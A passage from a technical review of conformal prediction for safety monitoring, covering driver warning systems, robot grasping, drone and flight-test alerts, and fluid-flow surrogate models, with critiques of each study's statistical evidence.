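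The poster's abstract mentions reliability analysis only as an example of what the possibility reading makes accessible. Gray and colleagues present the weights for a different input distribution as their own contribution. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (Gopakumar, Gray and others, 2024) builds prediction sets for a range of fast physics models. *Guaranteed prediction sets for functional surrogate models* (Gray, Gopakumar and colleagues, 2025) extends such sets to models whose output is a whole curve or field. It also treats the nested sets as a belief function, a close relative of a possibility measure, so that engineers can carry the uncertainty through later calculations. The paper index ML Anthology lists one more 2025 paper by Gray, on calibrated uncertainty for physics models. Gray and colleagues don't seem to have published a test of the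 2023 proposal.

### Warning drivers with about 50 unsafe examples

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an early study of conformal prediction for robot safety, takes a different approach that requires examples of failures. It presents a system that warns of danger, such as another car getting too close. The system's *miss rate* is the share of unsafe situations in which it gives no warning, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of safe situations in which it gives one.

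The method starts with past situations that turned out to be unsafe. For each, a model had predicted a safety score, such as the distance to the nearest car a few seconds later. The system warns about a new situation unless its predicted score is higher than nearly all of these past scores. Suppose there are 19 unsafe examples and the system stays silent only if the new score is higher than all 19. If the new situation is unsafe, it is exchangeable with the others, so its score is the highest of the 20 with probability 1/20, which makes the miss rate 5%. In general, a miss rate of ε requires about 1/ε unsafe examples.

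This guarantee differs from strong validity because it concerns only unsafe situations. Suppose the drone fails on 5% of flights. A warning system with a miss rate of 5% would let at most 0.25% of flights fail without a warning. Strong validity at a level of 0.04 only ensures that at most 4% of flights have a bound of 0.04 or less and then fail, which could be four-fifths of all failures.

The drawback is that the company has to collect failures. At a failure rate of 5%, it would need about 380 flights to get 19 of them. The 24 test flights had no failures, so a warning system based on those flights would have to sound on every flight.

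However, the failures can come from any source that produces the right kind of unsafe situation. Only unsafe examples affect the threshold, so a company can deliberately seek out dangerous situations and over-represent them in the data. Luo and colleagues checked this by deleting safe examples, and the results changed little. The supremum bound doesn't allow this, because it uses every test and the mix of tests must match the mix in use.

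The driving experiments used recordings of real traffic. The nuScenes dataset has 952 scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long, and a dataset from the company Lyft has about 16,000. An existing model predicted where nearby vehicles would go. A situation counted as unsafe if the distance to another vehicle fell below a threshold, with vehicles directly ahead treated as closer than those to the side. This left 50 to 70 unsafe calibration examples in nuScenes and about 50 in the Lyft data.

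The average miss rate over 100 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets never exceeded the theoretical limit, which is the target ε plus 1/(number of unsafe examples + 1). For ε = 5% and 50 unsafe examples, that limit is about 7%. The miss rates were within one or two percentage points of the target, and on nuScenes the false alarm rate was well below 1%.

A second experiment used a robot gripper and synthetic objects. The system had to warn when a grasp would fail, using a neural network's predicted chance of success as the safety score. With a target miss rate of 5%, it missed 5% of failures and raised false alarms on 11% of good grasps. With a target of 10%, it missed 10% of failures, and the false alarm rate fell to 4%. When Luo and colleagues replaced the network's predictions with random numbers, the miss rate still met the target, but the system raised false alarms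 on 90% to 95% of good grasps.

False alarms also rise quickly when there are too few failures. Luo and colleagues prove that if a warning system uses only the order of the scores, T unsafe examples can't support a miss rate of ε without a false alarm rate of at least

1 − (T + 1)ε.

With ten unsafe examples and a target of 2%, at least 78% of safe situations would set off the alarm. The recommended number of unsafe examples is about one and a half times the minimum, or about 30 for a target of 5%.

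Their comparison of the 1/ε examples the method needs with a number proportional to 1/ε² for standard statistical guarantees seems too favourable to the method. A fixed alarm threshold that catches all of 59 unsafe examples already gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%, so at that level the method reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about three.

The paper also describes the variation between the 100 Lyft splits as very low, because the variance of the miss rate was always below 0.003. But for a target of 4%, the variance was 0.0019, which gives a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, larger than the target itself. This is roughly what the Beta law predicts for 50 calibration examples, plus the noise from a similar number of unsafe test cases. One company's system could easily miss 1% of unsafe situations and another's 8%, even with the same method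 and amount of data.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is marginal. They argue that it suits an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, better than a company with a large fleet.

### Learning from a person who stops the flight

Luo and colleagues needed a formula for what counts as unsafe. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches simulated flights of a small drone and stops any that look unsafe. The drone's state at that moment, including its position and velocity, becomes an example of an error. The system then works as follows:

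1. For each error state, find the distance to the most similar other error state.
2. Sort these distances and take the k-th smallest as the threshold r, where k is the usual conformal rank.
3. During a new flight, give an alert whenever the drone's state is within r of any known error state.

A refined version also subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduces false alarms. Feldman and colleagues prove that the chance of a failure without an alert is at most ε times the failure rate. Their proof allows the same failures to define the dangerous region and to calibrate its size, which helps when failures are scarce. To calibrate the ordinary classifiers they used for comparison, they had to hold back 10 of 25 failures. The lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed is 1/11 (9%) with 10 failures and 1/26 (3.8%) with all 25.

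In the first experiment, the drone flew towards a goal without knowing where the obstacles were and crashed on 52% of flights. After calibration on 25 simulated collisions with ε = 0.2, the system stopped a flight whenever it raised an alert, and only 4% of 50 new flights ended in a collision. The theoretical limit was 0.2 × 0.52, or about 10%. Since more than half of the flights would otherwise have crashed, the alerts must have stopped about half of all flights before they reached the goal.

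The researchers repeated the calibration 20 times, each time with 25 new collisions, and tested each system on 500 flights. The average rate of failures without an alert was below the limit for every ε they tried. They report the false alarm rates only as curves. A random forest, a standard classifier, did about as well as their method after they adjusted the forest for the rarity of failures and calibrated it.

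The second experiment used a neural network that steers a drone through a gate from camera images. The researchers watched 200 simulated flights and flagged 45 as unsafe. In each of 20 repetitions, they calibrated on 30 of the unsafe flights and tested on the other 15. The average miss rate was again below the target, whichever method they used to summarise the images. But with only 15 unsafe flights in each test, a single miss changed the measured rate by almost seven percentage points.

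A third set of experiments shows that acting on a conformal guarantee can invalidate it. Feldman and colleagues had the drone avoid the suspected dangerous region. This lowered the collision rate only from 52% to 36%, although they had set ε to 0.1. The drone now flew along the edges of the region, where collisions are more likely, so its states no longer resembled those in the calibration data. A better design used the original controller until its plan would take the drone into the region, and then steered the drone towards the path of an earlier safe flight. This reduced the collision rate to 6%, close to the 5.2% suggested by multiplying ε by the original collision rate.

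A real drone flew 30 times, five times on each of six routes. Its warning system had been calibrated on 52 flagged flights out of 100 simulated ones, with a target failure rate of about 5%. The drone avoided some of the unsafe behaviour seen in simulation, such as flying through a ladder, but these flights tested the modified controller, not the warning system's miss rate. Even 30 successes on randomly chosen routes would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 9.5%, almost twice the target.

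The paper also suggests reading the conformal p-value during a flight as the probability that a person would raise a flag. This seems wrong, because the p-value measures how typical a state is of past failures. A state could have a p-value of 0.5 even if 98 of every 100 flights that pass through it end safely.

### Alerts for test pilots

Test pilots fly manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is uncertain, and they need to know when to stop. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) adapted the drone method to alert pilots 0.25 seconds before the aircraft breaks a limit. A person takes about that long to react to a simple signal, so a pilot would probably need more time.

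The researchers ran the experiments entirely in simulation, using a simplified aircraft model from members of the US Air Force's test pilot school. The pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second. A flight counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. For each flight, they drew the aircraft's unknown properties at random from a known range, and continued until they had 50 unsafe flights. A simple model predicted the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, and the system compared this prediction with the earlier failures.

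The monitor was built ten times, with 50 new unsafe flights each time, and tested on 500 flights. The average miss rate stayed below the target across the range tested. The miss rates and false alarm performance appear only in plots. With 50 failures, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2%.

One of the simpler alternatives scored each flight only by its predicted sideways acceleration, without using the earlier failures. It was the only alternative that Feldman and colleagues' method did not beat at avoiding false alarms. When engineers know the limit that defines failure, a score based on that limit seems hard to improve on, much as the signed score helped with the drone's landings. Feldman and colleagues expect their more general method to be useful when nobody can write the limit down, for example because it depends on a pilot's judgement.

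The average miss rate of this simpler score was slightly above the target, which they attributed to the small number of repetitions. That is plausible. With a target of 10% and 50 calibration failures, a single monitor's true miss rate has a standard deviation of about four percentage points, so an average over ten monitors could easily be one point too high.

### Predicting a whole flow of fluid

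*Operator learning for the 2D incompressible Navier-Stokes equations* (Wang, Gang and Deng, 2026) shows how scarce data affect the width of prediction sets, though the study has no failures in it. The researchers trained a neural network to predict how a simulated fluid swirls over time. They used 800 simulated flows for training, 200 for calibration and 200 for testing. Each prediction consists of 40,960 numbers, one for every point on a grid at each of ten times.

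A prediction set counts as covering a flow only if it contains all 40,960 true values. The score is therefore the largest error in the flow, after dividing each error by an estimate of the prediction's uncertainty at that point. Wang and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by training a second copy of the network on slightly noisy data and measuring how much the two copies' predictions differ. They average the differences over neighbouring points, because dividing by a value near zero would make the score very large.

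They then shuffled the 400 calibration and test flows into new halves 1,000 times, without retraining the networks. For a target of 96%, the results were:

| How the method estimates uncertainty at each point | Average coverage | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with a copy trained on noisy data | 96.01% | 3.79 |
| Same width everywhere | 96.04% | 4.19 |
| Laplace approximation, an approximate Bayesian method | 95.97% | 4.40 |
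| Randomly switching off parts of the network | 95.95% | 8.53 |
| A second network trained to predict the errors | 96.13% | 16.78 |

All five methods reached the target, but the widest sets were more than four times as wide as the narrowest. The method with the widest sets had to split the 800 training flows between two networks, 400 for each. When data are scarce, a more elaborate estimate of uncertainty can therefore produce wider sets than a simpler one.

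The new method's advantage over a constant width is about 10% in this table, but its exact size is uncertain because training is partly random. When Wang and colleagues retrained the second copy with the same amount of noise for another comparison, the half-width was 3.41 instead of 3.79. Without averaging over neighbouring points, the half-width rose to 84, although coverage stayed near the target.

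They report only prediction sets, but their score would suit the supremum bound well. Suppose a designer counts a flow as a failure if the swirl exceeds a limit at any point. The smallest score in that failure region is the smallest gap between the prediction and the limit, after dividing each gap by the uncertainty at that point. The usual count of calibration scores would then give one bound for the entire flow, instead of 40,960 separate bounds that the designer would have to add up.

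### How strong is this evidence?

The studies differ mainly in where their calibration results came from:

| Study | Calibration results | Source | Calibration sets tried | Miss rate or coverage | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion plasma | 500 simulations | Simulation | 1 | Plots only | Plots only |
| Driver warnings | About 50 to 70 unsafe cases | Real traffic | 100 reshuffles | Misses within 1 or 2 points of target | False alarms well below 1% (nuScenes) |
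| Robot grasping | Half of a large synthetic dataset | Simulation | 100 reshuffles | 5% missed, target 5% | 11% false alarms |
| Drone and obstacles | 25 collisions | Simulation | 20 new sets | Average misses below target | Plots only |
| Drone and gate | 30 flagged flights | Simulation | 20 reselections | Average misses below target | Plots only |
| Flight testing | 50 unsafe flights | Simulation | 10 new sets | Average misses below target | Plots only |
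| Fluid flow | 200 flows | Simulation | 1,000 reshuffles | 96.01% covered, target 96% | Half-width 3.79 |

Only the driving study calibrated on real-world events, and those were vehicles coming too close rather than crashes. The failures in every other study were simulated.

The agreement between target and result is a good check that the code works, but it is weak evidence that the coverage would hold in the real world. If researchers shuffle a pool of data at random before dividing it, the calibration and test cases are exchangeable by construction. The average coverage then has to match the theory, however badly the pool represents the real world. For 200 calibration flows and a target of 96%, the rank is 193, so the average coverage should be 193/201, or 96.02%. All five methods in the fluid-flow study were within about 0.1 percentage points of this.

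The same is true when researchers draw new calibration and test flights from one simulator. A real test of exchangeability would keep the data in the order they arrived. In the electricity study by Barber and colleagues, for example, coverage fell short with the records in their original order but not after they were shuffled. None of the studies in the table made this comparison. The 30 flights of the real drone came closest. Their p-values sometimes exceeded the alert threshold, which did not happen with the same controller in simulation, and Feldman and colleagues attribute this to differences between the simulator and reality.

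Average coverage over many calibration sets also doesn't show how much coverage varies from one calibration set to another, and an engineer has only one. With 200 calibration flows, the Beta law gives a 5% chance that a prediction set with nominal 96% coverage has true coverage below 93.5%. With 25 or 50 failures, the variation is much larger, as the Lyft results showed. Farid and colleagues had the same difficulty with their failure predictors for robots.

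The false alarm rates and the widths are more informative, because no theorem fixes them in advance. In the driving study, about 50 unsafe examples and an existing prediction model were enough for a useful warning system. That is encouraging for a company that has a good model and can safely collect near misses. The random scores in the grasping study and the very wide sets in the fluid-flow study show that a method can meet its target and still be of little use if the model or the score is poor.

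### Has anyone tested the supremum bound in the field?

No one seems to have published a field test of the supremum bound on an AI system, though one would be easy to overlook because researchers describe the same calculation in terms of p-values, plausibility or belief functions. Among the nearest published work, *Quantifying Epistemic Predictive Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction* (2026) proves the same result about split conformal prediction as Chau and colleagues. It uses the credal set to choose which cases to label and to decide when a classifier should decline to answer, and neither task involves a failure region. Jaber and colleagues compared their estimates with known failure probabilities, but on mathematical test problems and with intervals instead of a supremum.

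The two monitoring systems from Feldman and colleagues come closest to the supremum bound in one respect. If the only possible outcomes are "safe" and "unsafe", the failure region contains only "unsafe", and the supremum is the p-value of that outcome. Their monitors calculate a p-value of this kind, but they compare a new flight only with past failures. After a test campaign without failures, there is nothing to compare it with, and the p-value is 1. The supremum bound also uses the successful tests and is meant for this situation, but none of these experiments covers a campaign without failures.

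A company with long records from a robot could test the bound directly with existing technology. It could take 24 consecutive runs, calculate the bound for the next run from its predicted outcome, and note whether that run failed, then repeat this with the next 25 runs. Strong validity limits the share of these trials in which the bound is 0.04 and the run fails to 4%. If the trials were independent and this never happened, the company would need 74 trials to have 95% confidence that the share is at most 4%. That takes 1,850 runs, which a warehouse robot could supply but an experimental drone could not. The company would have to keep the runs in their original order, because shuffling them would hide the effects of wear, weather and software changes, which could make the bound fail.
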